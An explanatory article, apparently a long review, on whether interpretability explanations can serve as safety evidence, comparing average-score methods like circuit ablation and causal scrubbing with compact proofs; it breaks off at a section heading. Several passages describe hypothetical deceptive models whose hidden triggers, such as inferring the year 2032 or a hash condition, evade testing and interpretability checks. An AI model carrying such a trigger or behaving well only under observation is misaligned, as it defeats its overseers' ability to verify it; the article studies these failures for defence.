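# Worst-case and typical-case standards for interpretability explanations used as safety evidence

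## Which inputs a safety claim covers, and what an explanation leaves open

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns an input into an output, using the numbers inside the network as well as its outward behaviour. The field exists because developers design a training process that sets the network's weights (its numerical parameters), but nobody writes down, or necessarily knows, the method the finished network uses. Some researchers hope that a good account of that method could count as evidence that a system is safe to deploy. That depends on the standard the account has to meet. Researchers check most such accounts on ordinary inputs, but the failures that worry them most come from rare or hostile inputs, or from a signal that switches on behaviour nobody has seen before.

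### An explanation and its remainder

An interpretability explanation is an account of which internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour, and how. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model from Anthropic. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. The researchers found that a pattern of internal activity standing for Dallas leads to one standing for Texas, which combines with a pattern for "capital" to produce the answer. When they swapped the Texas pattern for a California one, the model answered Sacramento. That result is much of the reason to believe the explanation, because changing a pattern that merely accompanied the answer would not have changed the answer.

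A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers interpret as representing a concept, such as Texas. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. In this example, the circuit is the chain from Dallas to Austin. Ablation means replacing a component's activation with another value (zero, an average, or its value on another prompt) to see what changes.

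Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, so researchers train a small auxiliary network to find better units, called features. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features plus an error term. Lindsey and colleagues used a related network that predicts what several later layers of the original model will compute. A model that runs on such a substitute alone matches the original's output in only about half of cases. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the remedy, which is to add the error back at each layer. The outputs then agree, but partly because of error values that nobody has interpreted.

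The part of a network's computation that an explanation leaves out, its remainder, can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed by an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. An explicit error term can make up the difference between the reconstruction and the original activations, but that term then contains what Sharkey and colleagues call "everything else". A linear function of the original activations predicts much of this error, so the features miss some organised part of the computation as well as any noise.

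Explanations inform deployment decisions through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An explanation would be one piece of that evidence, alongside behavioural tests and outside safeguards. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends roughly this role, as one layer of defence among several, and calls the common assumption that understanding a mechanism makes a system safer largely untested.

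### Typical-case, tail and worst-case claims

The Dallas explanation, even if it is entirely right, covers one prompt. A safety case has to cover whatever people will type, and there are different ways of covering it. Write $M(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$. Let $D$ be the reference distribution: the set of inputs, with their frequencies, on which researchers build or score an explanation. Let $C$ be a catastrophe detector, a procedure that labels an output as catastrophic (1) or not (0). (The notation follows Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a research proposal on measuring rare failures.)

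- A typical-case claim is about average behaviour on $D$. For example, the average disagreement between the explanation and the model, $\mathbb E_{x\sim D}[\text{error}(x)]$, is small.
- A tail claim puts a number on a rare behaviour: $\mathbb P_{x\sim D}(C(M(x))=1)\le\delta$ for some stated small $\delta$.
- A worst-case claim holds for every input in a stated set $S$: $C(M(x))=0$ for all $x\in S$.

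An explanation can be very accurate on average and still be useless for rare inputs. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts a model's output on 99.9999% of inputs. If the model receives a billion queries a day, the explanation is wrong about a thousand of them, and its average accuracy doesn't show whether those thousand outputs contain misplaced commas or instructions for a weapon.

A tail claim depends on its input distribution $D$. If user behavior changes so that each input becomes at most $K$ times as common as it was under $D$, a failure probability of $\delta$ can grow to $K\delta$. At a billion queries a day, a failure with probability one in a trillion would occur about once in three years. If the inputs that cause it became a million times more common, it would occur about a thousand times a day. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about joint work at the Alignment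 Research Center, gives this as the main reason to care about probabilities too small for sampling to reveal. A worst-case claim doesn't depend on how often inputs occur, so a shift within $S$ cannot invalidate it. However, it covers only inputs in $S$, and a single counterexample there refutes it.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose testers draw $n$ inputs independently from $D$ and see no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$, so $p\approx 3/n$ when $p$ is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess drug trials, recommends the rule but warns that "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment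 lacks the suspected side effect.

A million clean tests therefore leave a bound of three failures per million. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, that bound allows up to about 3,000 failures a day, though the true rate may well be zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions processed daily in deployment. At the same traffic, a thousand clean tests allow up to about three million failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, equal to three days of traffic.

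The bound assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the deployment inputs. Even when they do, Jones and colleagues stress that evaluations can miss failures because of scale alone. The bound also assumes that somebody notices each failure, which is why the medical guide has reviewers ask how thorough the detection methods were. Finally, it covers only the average failure rate over $D$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that in drug trials the rule applies to subgroups too, but then $n$ is the size of the subgroup. If 2,000 of the million tests were in Welsh, the bound for Welsh speakers is 0.15%.

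### Where rare failures come from

The Alignment Research Center describes three ways a system can still fail after testing by a red team (people who search for inputs that make it misbehave). If the red team finds no such inputs, that result is much stronger evidence against some of these failures than against others.

Some failures arise in ordinary use, when a user happens to make a combination of requests that no tester considered and the model does something terrible. The $3/n$ rule works well for these failures if the tests resemble real use. Doubling the number of tests halves the bound, and the only difficulty is the cost of running them.

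An attacker, by contrast, chooses the input and will send it repeatedly, so its rarity in ordinary traffic no longer matters. Jones and colleagues found that many queries a model usually refuses still occasionally produce the harmful output. If a query works 0.5% of the time, an attacker who tries it a thousand times has a greater than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A red team's failure to break the system is still evidence about how much effort an attack takes, but attackers may spend more effort than the red team did.

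The remaining source is a trigger in the model itself, an input or condition that switches on behaviour the model doesn't otherwise show. Hilton gives the example of a model that internally infers the current year on every input. It behaves exactly as its developers want before 2032 and completely differently from 2032 on. A tester who doesn't examine the model's internals has to produce inputs that make the model infer that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles may not be enough, because a capable model could detect other details that don't fit. A cryptographic trigger would be even harder to set off. For example, the trigger might be any text whose hash (a fixed-length number computed from the text) begins with a long run of zeros, a condition that is quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to meet on demand.

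A deceptive mechanism is a structure that makes a model behave well under observation and badly when a trigger appears. Past behaviour is poor evidence against such a mechanism. Testing works when test inputs resemble future inputs in whatever respect governs the behaviour, but a deceptive model's behaviour depends on exactly the respect in which they differ, so running more tests of the same kind helps little. Suppose someone puts the chance that a model is deceptive at 10% and thinks a deceptive model would fail one test in a billion. A deceptive model would then pass a million tests with probability 0.999, and an honest model would pass them with probability 1, so a million clean tests lower the 10% only to about 9.99%. The same record would almost rule out an ordinary defect that affects one input in 100,000.

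The boundary is not perfectly sharp. The Alignment Research Center notes that a deceptive model could misbehave at random, at a constant rate low enough to get through training but high enough to matter over a much longer deployment. The $3/n$ bound then applies again. But if a model misbehaves only after a specific future event, and testers don't know of the event or cannot imitate it, they will not find the failure by trying inputs.

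Looking inside the network has its clearest appeal here, because the branch that checks the year is there whether or not anyone can write a convincing newspaper from 2032. Hilton hopes researchers could find that branch and disable it. But they might miss it, because it could be in the part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover.

### "Worst case" over inputs and over the model

Anyone who offers an explanation as safety evidence must settle which inputs the claim covers and what to assume about the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. People use "worst case" about both, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

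In interpretability, the distinction between best-case and worst-case understanding goes back to Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), which arranges the field's goals by difficulty and takes the terms from an earlier Hubinger proposal. Best-case transparency means understanding a chosen piece of a model, such as what a particular attention head does. Worst-case transparency means being able to determine whether a property exists anywhere in the model. The distinction is about which parts of the network are covered, not which inputs. One commenter found the names confusing and proposed "partial" and "comprehensive" instead.

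Hubinger argues for the harder goal because a model is safe only if no part of it is dangerous, and understanding some parts gives no assurance of that. Deception could sit in the parts nobody has understood, or in the way the understood parts interact. He wants comprehensive understanding because a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that are very hard to simulate, so nobody has an input that would trigger the misbehavior. The essay's middle levels have a circularity problem. They call for tools that can check the whole of a model that isn't trying to evade them, but someone who has only those tools cannot tell whether a model is trying to evade them.

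In practice, an explanation can satisfy one sense without the other. A researcher might label every component of a network by what it does on ordinary text. This covers the whole model, but only on typical inputs. A worst-case claim, as defined earlier, is always about inputs. The other sense is more clearly described as how someone treats what the explanation leaves out.

A toy case shows how much the treatment of the unexplained remainder matters. Suppose a network outputs a single number $M(x)$, and any output above 10 is a catastrophe. An explanation accounts for a part $g(x)$ that always lies between 0 and 4, leaving a remainder $r(x)$, so that $M(x)=g(x)+r(x)$. A catastrophe therefore requires $r$ to exceed 6. On a million sampled inputs, $r$ averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and never exceeded 6.

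A proof requires an upper bound on the remainder $r$, calculated from the weights, that holds for every input in $S$. If that bound is below 6, the claim is proved for all of $S$. If the best bound anyone can derive is 50, the proof fails, even if $r$ never exceeds 5.

A heuristic argument treats the remainder $r$ as structureless unless someone shows otherwise, based on an assumption its proponents call the presumption of independence. Under this assumption, $r$ is the sum of many small, unrelated contributions, so it follows a bell curve and has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being at least six standard deviations above the mean. The estimate changes if someone points out structure that the bell curve ignored.

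The explanation scores well on average because the remainder was small in the samples. But the samples can only show that the probability of $r>6$ is at most about $3/n$, or three in a million.

If $r$ instead contains a deceptive mechanism that adds 20 when a trigger appears, and none of the million samples contains the trigger, the average score does not change. The heuristic estimate stays at one in a billion, which is badly wrong, until somebody finds the mechanism. No valid proof can establish safety on any $S$ that includes the trigger, but proofs also fail for harmless networks whenever the bounds are loose, so a failed proof is by itself only weak evidence of such a mechanism.

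Nobody can yet bound the effect of what an explanation leaves out for a large model, but the form of a useful bound is fairly clear. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that current tools cannot make guarantees about what they miss. They want arguments showing that, given a simplified description of the network, changes confined to the neglected part cannot move a chosen safety-relevant quantity by more than some $\epsilon$. They hope to get there by adapting renormalisation, which physicists use to discard fine detail while keeping track of its effects. Their ideal is a strict limit on every neglected component, but they expect the attainable version to be probabilistic, which would still require specifying a distribution of inputs.

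## The view that explanations should be scored on average behaviour

Most interpretability researchers judge an explanation by experiment. They disable the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out and measure how well the rest still does the task, on average over many examples. If performance barely changes, they count the explanation as good. The score measures the explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour on a given metric and reference distribution. This standard is appealing because researchers can run the test on networks far too complicated for a proof, and a bad explanation can fail it.

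In a much-studied but now dated example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, completes one kind of sentence. Even in 2022, the model was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones.

### Scoring a circuit, step by step

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification, can be done by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Wang and colleagues found 26 that account for most of the model's preference for "Mary". Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others use that signal to steer a third group, the name movers, away from "John",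 so that the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the model's output. They replaced one head's signal with its signal from a sentence with different names, checked whether the preference for "Mary" fell, and then looked for the heads that fed the important ones.

Scoring such a circuit requires a dataset, which here was 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. This dataset is the reference distribution, and every number below is relative to it.

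The next step is to choose a metric. A language model gives each possible next token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) a raw score $z_t$, its logit, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{z_t}$. The logit difference is
$$z_{\text{Mary}}-z_{\text{John}}=\ln\frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}}.$$
Over 100,000 sentences, the full model's logit difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A common alternative is the KL divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities $P$ with the ablated model's probabilities $Q$ over all tokens:
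$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$
It is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ agree on every token. The logit difference depends only on the two names, and the full model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so a circuit could get the other likely words completely wrong without losing any of its score.

The researchers then choose what replaces the activations they remove. Zero is the simplest choice but is arbitrary, since later layers may rely on a component's usual level. The component's mean activation keeps that level and removes what varies between inputs. Researchers can also use the activation from another input. Wang and colleagues used means computed on sentences with three unrelated names. Every sentence in the original dataset repeats a name, so a mean over that dataset would still have indicated that a name was repeated.

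The last step is to score the circuit by comparing $F(C)$, the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is left intact, with $F(M)$, the average logit difference of the full model. The gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$ was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

When Wang and colleagues ran "only the circuit", they ablated just the attention heads outside it. The network's other main components, its MLP layers, kept running in full, and the model cannot do the task if all of them after the first are removed. The 87% therefore reflects the 26 explained heads working together with the MLP layers, which remain unexplained.

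### Completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally do this job took it over. An explanation that listed only the regular name movers could be faithful and still omit these backups.

They added a second criterion, completeness, to catch such omissions. The circuit and the full model should stay similar when the same heads are removed from both, so $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. There are too many subsets to check them all (26 heads alone have about 67 million), so they tested only some. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which built up $K$ to make the gap as large as possible, found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the faithfulness score is also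 87%, by coincidence). The sets it found usually mixed several kinds of head and had no obvious interpretation.

The minimality criterion tests whether the circuit includes unnecessary components. For each component $v$ of the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other components such that removing $v$ after removing $K$ clearly changes the logit difference. Every component passed, though for some the change was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

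A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why more than one criterion is needed. The simpler circuit lacked the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's 0.46. Random and class-by-class knockouts showed that it was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* later turned similar criteria into formal statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits.

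The greedy search is a kind of worst-case test over sets of heads, but each $F$ is still an average over the same sentence templates.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests which parts matter, but not whether the researchers are right about what those parts compute, because the result is the same however they label each attention head. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests both at once.

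The researcher first writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple computations and matches each computation to a part of the network. Suppose a network takes three numbers and should output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C and the third number are irrelevant.

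If the hypothesis is right, when the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation could equally well come from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. C's activation could come from any input. The algorithm makes every swap the hypothesis permits in the same run, working back from the output. For each part that supposedly matters, it draws a random input from the dataset for which the part should compute the same value, then does the same for the parts feeding into it. Parts the hypothesis treats as irrelevant get their activations from unrelated random inputs.

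Averaged over many runs, this gives a scrubbed loss $L_{\text{scrub}}$, where loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. Redwood Research report it on a scale between the original model's loss $L_M$ and the loss $L_{\text{rand}}$ that the model would have if the correct answers were shuffled:
$$\text{performance recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{rand}}-L_{\text{scrub}}}{L_{\text{rand}}-L_M}.$$

Redwood Research prefers to replace a component's activation with one from another input, rather than with zero or a mean, because researchers who call a component irrelevant usually mean that it carries no information the task needs, not that the network would work without it. A resampled activation resembles the component's normal output in every respect except its connection to the current input.

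They tried this on a small network that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They believed that two heads check whether the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of each parenthesis, and that a third checks whether a closing parenthesis ever comes too early. Specifying how the first two heads get their information recovered 88% of performance, and specifying this for the third recovered 84%. Specifying both recovered 72%, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and so can be wrong in more ways. They also tested induction, which means predicting B after a text of the form "A B … A". In a two-layer model, the simple account of how this works recovered only 35%. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised this to 86%.

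Such a percentage is hard to interpret. Zero is the score of a confident model marked against shuffled answers, which does worse than always giving the same hedged guess. A hypothesis can therefore score well above zero even when the scrubbed network does worse than that guess. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, admitted in a comment a few months after publication that he didn't really know how to interpret the numbers. He later described the main contribution as negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability. He thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another commenter replied that explanations of toy networks for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the same kind of test, which is compatible with Shlegeris's view.

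### Errors that cancel

Both methods compare one average with another, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3 on every sentence, and a circuit has a difference of 6 on half the sentences and 0 on the rest. Both average 3, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful even though it gives both names the same logit on half the sentences. Averaging the absolute difference between model and circuit on each sentence would give an error of 3. That standard is harder to meet because the explanation has to account for the model's random quirks as well as the mechanism of interest.

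Resampling introduces a subtler form of cancellation. Suppose two parts of a network add errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ to its output, and these errors are always equal, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. They contribute $\mathrm{Var}(e_1+e_2)=4\sigma^2$ to the squared error. If the hypothesis treats them as unrelated, the algorithm draws them from different inputs, and the contribution falls to $2\sigma^2$. This improvement can hide the damage scrubbing does when it disrupts a mechanism that the hypothesis left out.

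Redwood Research describe this problem and a related one. A network may use a rule of thumb that works only on some inputs, with separate components to suppress it elsewhere. On inputs where the rule works, the suppressing components only hurt performance. An explanation that omits them exaggerates how much the rule contributes, which can again offset another omission. They suggest letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever that changes the score most. They also accept that a later argument may overturn a good score.

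### The case for using these explanations as safety evidence

If a network passes every test, researchers can put an upper bound on its failure rate for inputs like the ones tested. An explanation based on common inputs might also be evidence about how the network handles rare ones, if the network has learned one general method and uses it wherever it applies.

The name movers are a small example. Wang and colleagues applied each head's own weights to the internal representation of a name and checked which tokens the result would promote. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation simulates a head that reads the name perfectly, whatever the sentence, so it is a reason to expect copying in untested sentences, provided that the head reads from the right place.

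The argument depends on mechanisms being general, and they might not be. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, point out that if a model handled every task differently, a circuit for each task would be no more useful than the full model. They tested whether tasks share mechanisms in GPT-2 Medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small, by comparing the names task with one about coloured objects. In the second task, the model reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must then give the colour of the pencil.

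The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. They differed mainly in how the model selects what to copy. In the names task, some heads steer the name movers away from the wrong name, while in the colours task, other heads steer them towards the right colour. The first kind of head was also active in the colours task, but its signal was spread over all the colours and didn't help. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the model should improve if these components behaved as they do in the names task. They adjusted four heads, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

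That result would be hard to get from a mistaken account of the circuit. It is better evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change before they made it. But it covers only two ordinary tasks, both of which involve copying one item from a list. Merullo and colleagues note that the published circuit for comparing numbers has essentially no overlap with the names circuit in GPT-2 small.

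The case for scoring explanations on average behaviour also rests on prediction. Sharkey and colleagues regard predicting a system's behaviour in advance as harder than monitoring it, but more desirable. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) proposes identifying the mechanism behind correct answers on familiar inputs, then checking whether the same mechanism is at work on an unfamiliar input to predict whether the model will be right. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) more cautiously suggests that full understanding may allow such prediction, and describes detecting generalisation failures as still a significant challenge.

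In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on synthetic tasks where several rules fit the familiar data perfectly but diverge on new data. Attention patterns on the familiar data predicted which rule a model would follow. But when they ablated the components behind those patterns, they found that some components suppressed the rule the patterns predicted. An internal pattern can therefore be a useful warning sign without being part of a faithful explanation. A safety case that relies on prediction needs evidence of successful predictions, and a high ablation score can't replace that evidence.

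### What a high score leaves open

Researchers who use this standard don't generally claim that it establishes safety. The 87% for the names circuit is a typical-case claim about one metric on 15 templates, not a probability of good behaviour or a bound on failures. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit fails the hardest of their tests. Separate experiments are needed to show whether such a circuit still describes the model on altered or adversarial sentences.

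Sharkey and colleagues cite a much stronger kind of claim that the field might one day support, namely that a network contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. Average scores are poorly suited to supporting this claim, even when the dataset is large. Causal scrubbing can use only the inputs it is given, and it cannot separate two features that always occur together in them. In the earlier example, a model behaves differently once it infers that the year is 2032. If every input in the dataset comes from an earlier year, the branch that checks for 2032 produces the same output every time. Replacing that output with its mean, or with the branch's output on another input, changes nothing. Researchers would correctly conclude that the branch plays no part in the behaviour they measured.

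## The view that explanations should yield proofs

Under the strictest standard for explanations, an explanation counts only if it helps to prove something about the network. This standard is appealing because a proof about all inputs must bound what every branch of the network can do, including a branch that stays inactive on every test input.

If a network accepts a finite number of inputs, a computer can prove how it behaves without an explanation by running the network on every input. For any network of practical use, this would take far too long, so the test of an explanation is whether it shortens the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on networks small enough to also check by brute force. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents their method as a way to grade any account of a network's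 mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

### The largest of four numbers

The task, called max-of-k, is to read k whole numbers and output the largest. In the main experiments, k was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network was a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with a single attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points. On average, they answered 99.92% of inputs correctly.

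The explanation is short. The head gives each number in the list a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in size, so the largest number usually dominates. It then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Everything else has little effect. For example, deleting the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position leaves accuracy essentially unchanged.

The theorems all have the form
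$$\mathbb E_{x\sim D}[f(x,M(x))]\ge b,$$
where $f$ is 1 if the network $M$ answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and $D$ gives every list the same probability. A proof combines a program that computes $b$ from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the program never returns a number above the true accuracy. The record of running the program completes the proof, so the researchers use the program's running time to measure the proof's length. The explanation guides how they write the program. If the explanation is wrong, $b$ is lower than hoped but still a valid lower bound on accuracy.

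Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained parts to the values that would most reduce the network's performance, rather than to a mean or a random sample.

### Longer proofs, tighter bounds

At one extreme is the brute-force proof, which runs the network on every list and gets its exact accuracy. At the other is the trivial proof that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work. The team wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, a "cubic" proof, and 100 variants of a faster kind. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

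| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | about 2 million | 31.6% |
| Trivial | none | 0% |

The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64. The proof relies on attention taking a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than repeating the worst of them would. If the network is right on the list 12, 50, 12, 30, on 7, 50, 7, 30 and on a few similar lists, it must also be right on 12, 50, 7, 30. The program therefore only has to check lists with at most three distinct numbers, which takes about four million times less computation than brute force.

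A faster proof requires more of the explanation. Because attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, the researchers can treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume that the network copies the most damaging one. In a network they examined in detail, this meant giving up on proving the network correct for about 7% of lists, those in which another number comes too close to the largest.

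The reduction in computation grows with the size of the task. The team trained another 604 networks on longer lists or larger vocabularies. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof took under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%.

The team measured how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the free numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour once the proof's assumed structure is accepted. Brute force leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000 and the sub-cubic proofs mostly about 8,000. More accurate explanations also tended to give better bounds. Some proofs approximate the attention scores by a single pattern, and networks that fit this pattern more closely tended to get higher bounds from proofs of the same kind. But across all the strategies, proofs that used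 more of the explanation gave worse bounds, because a shorter description loses more detail.

### A guarantee about the average

These theorems assume the worst about the remainder, but they bound only average accuracy and don't guarantee a correct answer on any particular input. A bound of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists, although the actual networks got only about 13,000 wrong. A planted trigger that made a network fail on a single list would lower its accuracy by six millionths of a percentage point, and the same theorem could still hold.

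The proofs establish more than the theorems state. The program reaches its bound by counting the lists for which it has proved that the answer is right, so those lists have a worst-case guarantee, and a planted failure would have to be among the others. That would be valuable in a safety case if the certified lists covered nearly everything users send, but the cubic proof leaves out about one list in twenty.

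For average accuracy alone, random testing gives a much tighter bound and needs no explanation, though the bound is not certain. Testing ten thousand random lists would typically find about eight errors, which would put the error rate below roughly 0.15% with 95% confidence, while the cubic proof only puts it below about 4.7%. Gross and colleagues see the proven bounds mainly as a measure of how well they understand the network.

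### How error terms accumulate

Bounds get loose when a proof treats related quantities separately. Suppose two parts of a network contribute $y$ and $-y$ to the output, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0. But bounding each part separately gives minimums of 0 and $-10$, so the lower bound on the sum is $-10$, as if $y$ could be 0 and 10 at the same time. The team found a way to move shared variation from one part to the other before taking the minimum, which raised the average sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. This only works for relationships that the researchers know about.

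Noise is harder to bound. The max-of-k networks compute their attention scores by multiplying four matrices. After the researchers subtracted the main patterns from each matrix, the remainders looked random. To complete a proof, they needed a bound on how much the product of these remainders could change the comparison between two numbers in a list. In one network, the largest change it could actually make was 1.85.

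The standard way to bound such a product is
$$\|ABCD\|\le\|A\|\,\|B\|\,\|C\|\,\|D\|,$$
where $\|A\|$ is the most that matrix $A$ can stretch any vector. This gave a limit of about 43. An even faster method, based on the sum of the squared entries of each matrix, gave 2,732, which is useless. The two sides are equal only if the direction each matrix stretches most lines up with the direction the next one stretches most. Random matrices rarely line up like this, but the obvious way to rule out such alignment is to multiply them, which the shorter proof was supposed to avoid. With cleverer shortcuts, the researchers got the limit down to 5.67, or to 97 in time proportional to the number of weights.

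All this happens within one layer. If each step of a longer calculation overstated the error by a factor of two, fifty steps would together overstate it by a factor of about $10^{15}$.

A proof also has to account for interactions unrelated to the behaviour being explained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, gives the example of a neuron that detects curves in images using the signal from an earlier curve-detecting neuron. Most researchers would accept this as an explanation if they could see the connection in the weights. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, they would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the earlier one's signal.

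Showing that something isn't there is often hard, even in pure mathematics. The digits of π look random, which suggests that a tenth of them are zeros, but nobody has proved it. A proof could use a pattern in the digits if there were one, but otherwise it has to exclude every pattern that would change the proportion. The outputs of some cryptographic hash functions pose the same problem. Cryptography can also hide a real mechanism from inspectors.

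ARC, which funded the max-of-k study, concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its heuristic estimate for the same networks approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and comes much closer to their true accuracy. Gross and colleagues are more hopeful, because they attribute weak bounds partly to gaps in understanding that better interpretability could close. But they also suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up. If they are right, even a complete account of what a network has learned would leave some error that no short proof can bound.

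### Better explanations of small networks

The max-of-k networks had no MLP layers, which circuit studies often leave unexplained. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (*Modular addition without black-boxes*, 2024) studied an MLP layer of 512 neurons in a transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 59 (so that 58 + 3 = 2). Earlier researchers had found what such a layer computes by running it on every input, but had not explained how. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons act like the thin rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve. The area is
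$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$
Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer, $k$ is one of a few frequencies, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

The error of such an approximation depends on the width of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. The team could therefore bound the error from the weights, without running the network on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. They found the same structure in another 150 networks. The leftovers in the max-of-k networks had no comparable pattern to exploit.

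Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer of 128 units, to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had offered different explanations of how networks do this.

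To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues build an idealised network that follows it exactly. For each pair of inputs, they calculate how much higher the idealised network scores the right answer than the best-scoring wrong one. They then bound how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. If the lead is bigger than this bound, the real network must answer that pair correctly. The proportion of pairs that pass is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

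When they converted one of the earlier explanations into a proof, it gave a bound of 0% for every network. A proof based on their own explanation, which draws on both earlier ones, gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and took about a third as long as brute force. It gave 0% for roughly half the networks, but many of those lack structure that the explanation assumes, so the failed proofs revealed a real gap in the explanation.

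Experiments on the networks' internals had not revealed the weakness of the earlier explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated its proponents' tests on a network for which they knew the explanation couldn't hold, and the results still supported it. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a poor bound as only weak evidence against it. The earlier explanation does contain true observations, and Wu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof.

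### Circuits certified over a region

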